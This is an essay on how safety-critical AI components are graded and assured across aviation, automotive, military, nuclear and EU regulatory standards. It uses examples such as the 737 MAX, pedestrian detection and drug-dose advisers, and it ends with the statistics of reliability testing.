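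More rigorous software work would not have helped much, because the software did what Boeing had specified. Engineers at each later step accept the severity grade and check whether the design is good enough for it. A grade that is too low therefore leads to weaker requirements, less analysis and fewer tests, yet the paperwork can still be complete and consistent.

There were other causes. A repair shop had wrongly calibrated the Lion Air sensor, and the aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the tail's motor and reached Jakarta safely. Boeing's assumption had some basis, since some pilots could cope, but a failure that only some crews survive is still catastrophic. The Ethiopian pilots also cut the power, but they could not move the tail by hand at high speed. When they turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose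 down again.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree. The FAA also revised its guidance, partly because Congress had told it to make manufacturers document pilots' response times. A manufacturer that relies on the crew now has to verify that they will notice the problem and can be expected to act in time, and to consider what happens if they act late or not at all. The FAA still does not think anyone can usefully estimate the probability of pilot error, so the grade still depends on expert judgement.

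The driverless car's makers could make a similar mistake about the lorry. If they decided that at least nine in ten lorry drivers would avoid a car that stops without warning, ISO 26262 would let them lower the third score from 3 to 2 and the hazard from ASIL C to ASIL B. Every later engineer would then work to ASIL B. If the estimate came from alert drivers on a test track, it could be badly wrong for tired drivers at night.

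### Does rigour show that a component is reliable?

Even when a component is assigned the right level, one objection is that assurance levels measure effort. Completing 71 objectives shows how hard people looked for errors but not how many remain. The safety analysis of an airliner may therefore include careful failure rates for the wiring but none for the software that uses it. In practice, analysts leave design errors out of the calculation, which gives the same total as assuming there are none.

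Defenders of the system point to its results. Bloomfield and Rushby, longtime researchers in the assurance of critical systems, write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to check that a system met its safety requirements. They trace all the failures to the requirements themselves, and give the 737 MAX as a typical, if egregious, example. They add that the checking methods are fairly elementary, mostly code review, automated code analysis and testing, and that the industry knows how to use them, though they take time and money.

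This is strong evidence that the process as a whole works. If modern airliners had flown a billion hours without an accident caused by a coding error, we could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such accidents, for all the software on board combined, was below about three per billion hours. No feasible test programme could provide that much evidence for a new aircraft.

The record is weaker evidence for the levels themselves. Airliners also have redundant computers, trained pilots and investigators who find faults before they kill anyone, so it is hard to tell how much the rigour contributed. The record also doesn't show how much safer level A software is than level B software, if at all, which engineers would need to know to justify treating two Bs as equal to an A. And it describes old programs, while a new one could be worse. The levels are probably best understood as a sensible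 way to divide effort that has worked well for one kind of software.

Bloomfield and Rushby observe that engineers usually base their confidence in a critical system on a strong understanding of how it works, which they seldom have for machine-learned behaviour. An engineer can compare the line of code that applies the brakes with a written requirement, but nobody has written down exactly which arrangements of pixels count as a person. The pedestrian detector's makers could therefore follow every step that produced aviation's good record and still be unable to show that the detector meets a written requirement, which is the main thing those steps check.

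## When does an AI component count as safety-critical?

Before engineers can give a component an assurance level such as a DAL or an ASIL, somebody has to recognise that its failure could hurt people. This is easy for a pedestrian detector but harder for software that gives advice, cuts costs or plans work. Lawmakers and standards bodies have written several tests for whether a component is safety-critical, and these sometimes give different results.

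Three more invented systems, along with the car's emergency braking, help show why. A drug-dose adviser recommends how much blood thinner to give a hospital patient, and a doctor decides. A grid-dispatch optimiser calculates the cheapest way to meet electricity demand and sends each power station an output instruction every five minutes, without waiting for approval. A maintenance scheduler uses sensor readings to choose when an airline's mechanics should inspect each aircraft, and the airline's planners normally accept its dates.

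### Purpose and failure in European law

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk by being a "safety component" of a product. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, a component counts as a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

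The maker has a lot of control over the purpose test. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published shortly before the amendment, the evidence for a system's purpose is its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A carmaker could therefore describe lane assistance as a convenience, but it would still meet the failure test because unexpected steering can cause a collision. In another of the Commission's examples, AI that tunes a household gas burner to save fuel is a safety component if the burner's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only chooses when to heat the house is not, since the worst outcome is discomfort or a larger bill.

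The amendment also excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment's official text, explains that the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. But the paragraph after the exclusion overrides it for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The exclusion therefore removes very little, since a system that endangers nobody when it fails would rarely have met the definition anyway. It may matter for property, because the definition includes danger to property but the override does not mention it. For example, an optimiser whose failure could only damage an empty warehouse seems to stay excluded.

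A component can be a safety component without being a critical single component. The definition doesn't distinguish between levels of severity, so a lift door that could bruise someone qualifies just as a pedestrian detector does. It also doesn't mention backups. appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), published before the Act became law, noted that it was unclear whether a component still counts if it has a backup. A pedestrian detector with a backup clearly still counts, because of its purpose. The gas burner is less certain, since an independent cut-off might keep an AI malfunction from endangering anyone.

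Under the EU AI Act, an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product falls under one of the EU laws that the Act lists and that law requires an outside assessment. The duties for these high-risk systems start on 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For cars and aircraft, hardly any of the Act's articles apply directly, and the requirements have to come through each industry's own rules. EASA proposed such rules for aviation in November 2025.

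The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the group to which the duties apply directly. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this on behalf of European trade unions. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a worker. The forklift's braking system still fits the definition, but its duties will now come from separate machinery rules, which the Commission has until August 2028 to update. The duties for other products start the same month, so the change should delay workers' protections only slightly if the Commission meets its deadline. The unions' stronger point is that nobody yet knows which safeguards the machinery rules will keep.

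### Severity and control in a military standard

The US Department of Defense uses MIL-STD-882E, a standard from 2012 that it amended in 2023. Engineers first grade the worst mishap the software could contribute to. The top grade, catastrophic, includes a single death. They then choose one of five control categories:

- Software in category 1 is autonomous. It controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can reliably step in before a mishap.
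- In category 2, an independent safeguard has time to step in.
- In category 3, someone or something else must complete the software's command, or the system has several independent safeguards against each hazard.
- Software in category 4 only provides information that influences decisions, and avoiding a mishap does not depend on anyone acting on it.
- Software in category 5 has no effect on safety.

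The severity and the category together give a criticality index, which sets how much work the engineers must do.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant, fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

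At index 1, engineers have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software thoroughly. At index 2, they can leave out the code analysis. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a paper for the US Navy, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) argue that engineers probably cannot complete the index 1 tasks for a learned function, because existing code-analysis methods do not work on a trained model. They recommend adding safeguards until the function reaches category 3. For software that controls hazardous hardware or provides safety-critical information, and whose failure could be catastrophic, they regard category 3 as the safest category available, which makes index 2 the least demanding index the function can get.

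This test comes closest, of those in this section, to measuring how much depends on a component. Its weakness is that engineers have to judge in advance whether a safeguard would work. Boeing's engineers made such a judgement about the 737 MAX when they assumed pilots would recognise and counteract a faulty activation of MCAS.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, instead classifies AI by its position relative to the safety function, which keeps equipment in a safe state or returns it to one. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

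Level A is for AI inside a safety-related system. The level is A1 if the AI can make decisions automatically and A2 if it cannot, for example because it only runs diagnostics. Level B is for AI that engineers use only while developing such a system, and it divides into B1 and B2 in the same way. Level C is for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. Level D is for AI that is also outside the safety function but does not affect it, because engineers have separated the two well enough.

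TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods to fill the gaps. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. One component can contain technology from several classes. The code libraries that run a pedestrian detector's neural network could be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. At level D the class makes no difference, because the separation provides the protection.

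The levels do not account for how severe a failure would be. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a German occupational-safety commentary on a draft of the scheme, objected that the draft did not consider the actual risk from the whole system. The published levels have the same gap, since AI that makes automatic safety decisions is A1 whether its failure could pinch a finger or derail a train. The gap matters less if engineers also use a standard that grades severity.

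ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as a document for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 3, listed as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is a set of examples, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) still described TS 22440 as a committee draft.

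Flehmig and colleagues' own system, which is for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen, is a good test of the boundary between C and D. When hydrogen leaks, the AI forecasts where the gas will spread, so that operators can act before it is concentrated enough to burn. If it does reach that concentration, a conventional system shuts the refuelling down. They put the forecaster at level D because this shutdown does not depend on the AI.

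Level C looks like a better fit. The forecaster is meant to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and TR 5469's examples of level C include AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The choice matters because a model may keep learning while in use at level D but not at level C. A wrong forecast could also reassure operators who would otherwise have acted, leaving the automatic shutdown as the last protection.

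### Advice that people come to rely on

EASA (2026) proposed to aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that assurance effort for AI tools used by airlines, manufacturers and other approved organisations should depend on both the risk and how far people rely on the AI. Under the proposal, a tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its use) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such checks, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

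Both "fully" and "independently" are hard conditions to meet. A doctor who glances at a recommended dose and finds it plausible has not fully verified it. A pharmacist who sees the recommendation before working out the dose may be influenced by it, so that check is not fully independent.

People may also check less as they come to trust the tool. Suppose the dose adviser recommends a dangerous dose for one patient in 1,000. At first, doctors work out every dose themselves and catch 95 per cent of the errors, so 5 patients in 100,000 receive a dangerous dose. After a year of good advice, they work out only one dose in ten and catch 9.5 per cent of the errors. About 90 patients in 100,000 now receive a dangerous dose, 18 times as many as before, although the software hasn't changed.

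A classification made before the adviser's launch would not reflect this change. The hospital's records might not show it either, because doctors who rarely change a recommendation could be checking carefully and agreeing, or not checking at all. To find out, the hospital could occasionally ask doctors to write down a dose before they see the recommendation. If they write down a different dose but accept the adviser's anyway, the adviser is no longer just a second opinion.

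EU law avoids this difficulty for some systems by giving no credit for human review. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change the high-risk status of systems in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure. This stops makers from avoiding the high-risk duties by adding a reviewer who approves everything, but it also ignores reviewers who do good work. EASA's approach would give credit for good review, though someone would have to keep measuring whether the checks still happen.

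### Four cases compared

The table applies each test to the four systems, assuming that the worst failure of each system could kill someone. It extends EASA's distinction beyond aviation for comparison.

| System | EU safety component? | TR 5469 level | MIL-STD-882E | Do people rely on it unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Yes, by purpose and failure | A1 | Category 1, index 1 | Yes |
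| Drug-dose adviser | Yes, by failure | C or A2 | Category 3 at best, index 2 | Only if doctors stop checking |
| Grid-dispatch optimiser | Disputed | C | Category 2, index 1 | Yes |
| Maintenance scheduler | Doubtful | C | Category 3 at best, index 2 | Yes |

The tests give the same result for emergency braking. Their results are fairly close for the dose adviser, which EU law would probably classify as high-risk whether or not it met the definition of a safety component. An AI system that is itself a regulated product can be high-risk if the law requires an outside assessment, and EU medical-device rules generally require one for software that guides treatment.

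The classifications differ most for the optimiser. Its purpose is to save money, but a bad schedule could black out a region and kill people who depend on medical equipment at home. Control-room staff may have time to step in, so the military standard puts it in category 2, with the same index as the car's braking. It also seems to be a safety component under the EU's override.

But electricity supply has its own route to high-risk status. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the draft guidelines limit this route to AI that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes optimisation. An explanatory passage in the original Act describes these safety components as ones the infrastructure can function without. On that reading, the case for calling an optimiser a safety component would be weaker if the grid could not run without it, which seems backwards. The guidelines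 are a draft that predates the amendment, and the European Commission (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Whether the scheduler counts as a safety component under EU law depends partly on where it runs. The European Commission treats detecting worn parts as a safety function if neglecting them could hurt someone. But a safety component has to be part of a product, and a program on an airline's office computer is arguably not part of an aircraft. EASA's distinction applies more directly to the scheduler, because planners act on its dates without checking them.

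The airline could change that with a simple check. Its engineers could set a latest safe inspection date for each part without using AI, and an ordinary program could reject any later date. The scheduler would then choose only among dates the engineers had already accepted. Emergency braking has no equally simple check, because verifying that the road is empty means detecting pedestrians again.

A component's purpose is therefore a poor guide by itself. The cost-cutting optimiser could do more harm than many devices sold as safety equipment. It makes more sense to classify a component first by the harm its failure could cause, and to lower that classification only for checks that have been shown to work.

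### When the maker does not know the use

All these tests require someone to know what the component is for. The maker of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, often doesn't know this. One customer may use the model to write advertisements while another builds a drug-dose adviser on it.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the "upstream" work of model makers, who test what a model can do in general, from "downstream" safety engineering, which examines a system in its actual setting. Its example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot has to limit its force around frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

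Car engineers have a partial solution, known in ISO 26262 as a "safety element out of context". A supplier develops a part for an assumed use, and the carmaker later checks that the assumptions hold. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor developed this way. A car might have a motor at each wheel, motors only at the back, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. The supplier had to consider every arrangement because the same failure can have different effects in each. The researchers found this harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its maker could not list them all.

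McDermid and colleagues suggest that model makers could instead pass on the general ways in which their models go wrong, so that downstream engineers can work out the specific hazards. A maker might report, for example, that its model is less reliable on text unlike its training data. The dose adviser's developers could then investigate whether it misreads a hospital's unusual abbreviation for micrograms as milligrams, which would make the dose a thousand times too large. The researchers present this as a subject for research, not an established method. General test scores are hard to use for the same reason. Safety engineers may want fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while attempts to get round a model's safeguards can succeed in tens of per cent of cases. Whether that matters for the dose adviser depends on who can send it text and what happens to its answers.

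EU law will require suppliers to share some of this information. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Separately, companies that supply a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker on what information, access and help they will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt from this second duty unless the component is a general-purpose model.

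The exception for original providers seems reasonable, since a company that forbids a use should not have to support it. But a provider could forbid the use in every contract to avoid that work, and customers who ignored the ban would have less information about the system they were building on. The written agreement also depends on the supplier knowing about the product, and a small developer who buys access to a model online might never mention that the product calculates doses.

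These duties start with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 for areas such as critical infrastructure and August 2028 for regulated products. They aren't among the few articles that apply directly to cars. If the driverless car's makers build their pedestrian detector on another company's model, they will have to negotiate for information about the model's known failure modes, unless the car industry's own rules come to require disclosure.

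## How much may an AI component be trusted with under current standards?

A safety-critical AI component must meet the rules for safety-critical software, and most of those rules date from when people wrote every program by hand. Meeting some of them with a neural network takes almost no effort.

NASA's *SWE-023*, a page of the agency's software handbook, contains two measurable criteria for safety-critical code. Tests must run 100 per cent of the code, and each component's cyclomatic complexity must be 15 or lower. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a program, which for most code equals the number of decision points plus one. A project that misses either figure must explain why in a risk assessment. Both criteria are sensible for ordinary software, because a line that no test has run may contain an error, and engineers can check a program with few paths more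 thoroughly than one with many.

The code that runs one layer of the driverless car's pedestrian detector takes each unit in turn, multiplies every input by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. That takes two loops and one "if", so the complexity is 4. It would still be 4 if the layer had ten million weights, because the weights are data, not code. One photograph of an empty street runs both loops and will almost certainly produce both positive and negative totals, so a single test runs every line. The same test would even satisfy aviation's strictest coverage rule, which applies to DAL A software, because the "if" has only one condition. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) also notes that one test case can give a neural network 100 per cent coverage.

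But that test covers very little of what the detector does. Each unit is on if its total is positive and off otherwise, and for any one pattern of on and off units, the whole network computes a single linear formula. A network with 1,000 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. Many of them can't occur, but the photograph tests only one of those that can. In a hand-written program, these alternatives would be branches in the code and both criteria would count them, but in a network they depend on the weights, which neither criterion measures.

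Aviation engineers also use coverage to find code that may do something no requirement calls for. They derive their tests from the written requirements, then look for lines that the tests never ran. This works because they can trace each line back to a requirement. They can't do so for a weight, since no particular weight is there to detect people in wheelchairs. If the detector has learned from its training images to expect pedestrians only at crossings, there will be no line that the tests missed to reveal it.

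Another of NASA's criteria does apply to the weights, because it requires projects to test the values of any loaded data that affect hazardous behaviour. An engineer can compare a stored pressure limit with the limit in the requirements, but a weight has no correct value on its own. Projects can therefore test the weights only by testing the whole detector, and the criterion doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

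### What the draft aviation standard covers

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, a European organisation that writes aviation standards, set up a joint committee to fill this gap. Its draft standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

The draft defines a "machine-learning constituent" as one or more models plus the data processing they need to run, which engineers assure as a single unit. For the pedestrian detector, it would include the neural network, the program that shrinks each camera image to the size the network expects, and the program that merges overlapping detections of the same person. Grouping them makes sense because even a good network will miss people if its input images are the wrong shape. Existing standards still cover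 everything outside the constituent.

Within the constituent, engineers carry out "learning assurance", planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the result performs well enough, including on new data. The detector can illustrate the steps, although an aviation standard does not bind the car's makers.

The makers would first set requirements, such as the distance at which the detector must find a person and the share of people it may miss. They would also define the conditions in which it must work, perhaps city streets by day and under street lighting.

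The makers next set quality criteria for the data, collect and label images, and divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and the final test. Much of what a programmer would once have put into code now has to go into this step. The makers also have to justify how many images they need of each kind, such as people in wheelchairs at night.

They then build and train the model, and verify the model and the datasets against their requirements. EASA, whose guidance follows similar steps, also expects a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the model could do in use than in development. In a simple statistical example, if the makers test the detector on n independent images, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that its true error rate exceeds the measured rate by more than √(ln 20 / 2n). With 10,000 images, that is about 1.2 percentage points. This limit is loose for a safety-critical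 function, and it holds only if the test images represent the streets where the car will drive.

Finally, the makers move the trained network onto the car's own computer. They may have to round the weights to fewer digits, which can change some of the network's outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to put the software and hardware together before they can confirm that the installed model still matches the trained one, because checking the pieces individually can't show this.

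SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. It also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. These two statements are consistent only if a "correct" model is one that makes no more errors than its requirements allow. This differs from ordinary software assurance, where engineers normally correct the errors they find. The permitted error rate therefore matters. If the detector examines ten images a second and is right about 99.9 per cent of them, it makes 36 errors an hour. Whether any of these is dangerous depends on how many occur in a row and what is in the road at the time.

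### The limit at DAL C

The committee allows only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the model must not keep learning in service. This excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It therefore also excludes most current chatbots, because their makers use reinforcement learning for part of the training. The committee plans to cover more techniques in a second issue.

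The draft also applies only up to DAL C, the level for failures with major effects, which is two levels below catastrophic. The committee presents this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, so it is not a finding that learned models are too unreliable for functions whose failure would be more serious. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

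The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a separate study of reinforcement learning for June 2027. The August 2025 draft still had the limit at DAL C, but the committee could change it before publication.

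This limit does not necessarily keep learned models out of catastrophic functions. The aviation rules for splitting levels allow a level C component to share such a function with an independent level A component. Whether the draft standard allows this for a learned model depends on whether the limit applies to whole functions or to individual components. The committee says engineers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment leads to a level above C. A hazard assessment grades whole functions, so this could exclude any model that contributes to a catastrophic one. But the level the committee gives is the kind that engineers assign to individual pieces of software and hardware. If the limit applies to those, a level C model can share the function with an independent level A component.

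EASA set out a similar policy in a 2024 concept paper, its early guidance for companies seeking approval for AI. An AI constituent may not contain anything at assurance level A or B, and engineers may not lower the level of any item inside it. Two neural networks in one constituent therefore can't each be given a lower level because the other backs it up, and any level A item paired with a network would have to be outside the constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the policy more broadly, as ruling out any reduction justified only by the model being part of a larger system. The narrower interpretation fits EASA's wording better, since the ban refers to items "within" constituents. A manufacturer would be wise to get EASA's agreement before designing an aircraft that relies on the narrower interpretation.

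Even if regulators accept the arrangement, it helps only where somebody can build the level A partner. A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image could work alongside a conventional radio landing system, and the aircraft could abandon the landing if the two disagreed. The car has no partner for recognising pedestrians, because no conventional program does it well enough. A simple radar check could prevent false braking by blocking hard braking when it detects nothing ahead, but the car would then fail to brake for any pedestrian the radar missed.

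### Europe's rules and America's projects

EASA's 2024 policy is more permissive than the draft standard about unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels. It accepts such models at DAL D, while the draft leaves them out. But the policy is stricter about air traffic management, where it excludes the two highest of the four software levels and the draft excludes only the highest. A model at the second-highest level could therefore follow the draft standard in full and still not be acceptable to EASA. EASA says it set its limits because there is little operating experience with its guidance and because nobody yet has an accepted way to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels.

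EASA has since started to turn the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it responded to the AI Act with NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and prohibits safety-related systems from learning while in operation. Developers can still retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change. A second proposal will link these general rules to existing aviation regulations. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements specific to each area of aviation.

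In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit facts and rules), and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Advanced automation is the highest of EASA's levels of authority, which describe how much the AI does without a person. These levels are separate from the DALs. An AI that adjusts cabin lighting without supervision, for example, would have a lot of authority but a low DAL. Guidance on advanced automation therefore doesn't by itself let AI perform functions whose failure would be catastrophic. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for AI that acts under human supervision, and none until 2050 for AI that nobody can override.

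The new issue may loosen the limit in one respect. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters, describes a "net safety benefit" provision. If a manufacturer shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower the system's required level by one. This would matter most for a model that needs DAL B, because a reduction to C would bring it within the 2024 limit. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures. If EASA adopts the provision, it would be an important change, because aviation rules have traditionally given no credit for accidents that a system prevents.

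The FAA has moved more slowly on rules and is learning from individual projects, starting with less critical functions. Its first notable case was a small neural network from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at DAL D. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. They then agreed on how this evidence would meet the existing regulations. The network is easier to assure than a pedestrian detector because it replaces a conventional algorithm, which needs much more computing power. Engineers can presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for as many flights as they like, whereas a person has to label every pedestrian.

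The FAA also has doubts about the draft standard, because the standard concentrates on how engineers develop a model instead of how the finished model behaves. Critics of assurance levels make a similar complaint about ordinary software. The FAA has told manufacturers that it expects requirements on the model itself and evidence that the installed system meets them. The requirements would cover the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, how much an output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

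These questions suit the pedestrian detector better than NASA's coverage and complexity criteria do. The last one is probably the hardest. Engineers can list the valid inputs of an altitude adviser, such as weight, temperature and wind, and check that the data cover each range, but nobody can list all the images a street could produce for a pedestrian detector.

An FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), reviews ways to check AI and machine-learning models. It describes great potential for them in flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify these uses with confidence. The underlying project ended in September 2024, so the report is more useful for understanding the problem than for finding the latest methods.

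### Cars rely on an argument

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities and depend on learned models to detect pedestrians. By the scoring in ISO 26262, pedestrian detection is at ASIL D, the car industry's highest level. ISO 26262 recommends much the same coverage measures as aviation, so it has the same problem with neural networks. But the industry's newer standards deal with this by requiring a convincing argument, and they set no maximum level for a learned component.

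ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and a companion standard for systems that work as designed but do not perform well enough. It has developers derive safety requirements for the AI, manage its data, test it, monitor it in use and assemble the results into an assurance argument. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers whole vehicles that operate without a human driver. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of that case. It lists many hazards and mistakes for developers to consider, but doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark for safety.

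Under this approach, the makers of the driverless car might claim that it brakes for pedestrians on mapped city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour. They would support the claim with test results, an analysis of the training data, records from supervised driving and a plan for monitoring the fleet. An assessor could then object that none of the test images shows someone lying in the road. The makers would have to produce the missing evidence, change the car or narrow the claim. An assessor who knows the subject well can expose weaknesses in this way that a checklist would miss.

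The safety-case approach depends heavily on the assessor, because the makers choose the claims and most of the evidence, and they usually have a financial reason to find the evidence sufficient. The assessor has to find out what is wrong with a bad safety case, whereas an aviation regulator can reject a proposal for a DAL A neural network by citing the limit. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and UL 4600 is voluntary, so no federal official has to accept the safety case before the cars carry passengers.

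Aviation and driving also differ in what AI would replace. Airliners already fly safely with conventional computers and trained pilots, so passengers lose little if regulators delay AI. Driverless cars would replace human drivers, who kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States alone. An aircraft in flight can't stop, whereas a car usually can when its computer's output is uncertain, although a lorry behind may then hit it.

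While developing its draft, the aviation committee considered UL 4600 and other work on assuring machine learning. It took ideas from this material but still set a limit.

### A different kind of limit in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators were cautious about software long before they had to consider neural networks. European regulators, in their common position on safety-critical software, advise caution about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Such a system therefore can't by itself meet a requirement that a reactor fail to shut down no more than once in 10 million demands. Designers could add a hard-wired shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands, which would bring the combined figure to one in 10 million if the two systems fail independently.

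Applied to AI, a rule like this has some advantages over a maximum DAL. It covers all software, so nobody has to argue over whether a program counts as machine learning. It also lets the software contribute to the most critical functions while limiting how much the rest of the plant can depend on it. But the designers would still have to show that an AI component fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, which could be very difficult for a component that interprets images.

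Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has published a report on AI whose measures for dealing with failures include tolerating them and having either automatic systems or people supervise the AI. These measures all assume that the AI will sometimes fail, which suits an industry used to giving reactors more than one means of shutting down.

### For and against a fixed limit

A fixed limit is most useful when nobody agrees on what good evidence would look like, and EASA says there is no such agreement for the highest levels. Without a limit, each manufacturer would bring its own argument and statistics, and officials would have to decide whether a novel method was good enough while the company waited to sell aircraft. Companies under commercial pressure can persuade themselves that weak evidence is good enough. A limit also lets manufacturers gain experience where a mistake is less likely to kill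 anyone.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems must meet the same standards as any other aviation system, and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. The demand for equal standards is hard to dispute, but the objection to opaque systems is less convincing as a general rule, because it would exclude a network even if engineers had excellent evidence that it consistently outperformed everything else.

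The limit also depends on a correct severity grade. For the 737 MAX, Boeing graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which corresponds to DAL C. If Boeing had used a neural network to decide when to push the nose down, the limit on learned models would not have stopped it. The limit could make such mistakes more common, because a manufacturer that wants to use AI in a hazardous function has a new reason to argue that the function is only major.

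Another objection is that the same limit applies to very different models. A small network with three inputs and a known right answer for each combination has the same maximum level as a network that processes video. Engineers could plausibly test the small network across its whole range, so a rule based on the evidence for each model would be fairer. It would also be harder to apply, since regulators would have to set a limit for each model.

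The most serious objection to a limit is that it can increase deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 100 pedestrians a year in some city and driverless cars on the same streets would kill 60. A rule that kept learned detectors out of ASIL D functions would keep those cars off the road, and 40 more people would die each year. If the car industry had copied aviation's limit, there would be no driverless taxis, because no conventional component could replace the detector. This argument depends on the cars really being safer, and companies could easily claim this before they had the evidence.

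A fixed limit therefore seems reasonable for now in airliners, where a proven alternative exists, but much harder to justify in cars. EASA says it will revisit its limit as experience accumulates, but experience with less critical systems may not be enough to justify relaxing it. A million flight hours without a failure at DAL C would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about three per million hours. That is lower than the rate aviation accepts for a major failure condition, but about 3,000 times the rate it accepts for a catastrophic one.

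## Can testing or proof show that an AI component is reliable enough?

The limit of about three failures per million hours, after a million hours without one, can be derived by assuming that a component fails at a constant average rate. If that rate is p per hour, the probability that the component runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, engineers need a test long enough that a component with rate p would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. Setting e^(−pT) to 0.05 gives T = ln 20 / p, which is about 3/p hours.

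Showing that a component meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need 340 years. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. The test hours also have to resemble real use, since a clean record on empty motorways is poor evidence of reliability on city streets at night.

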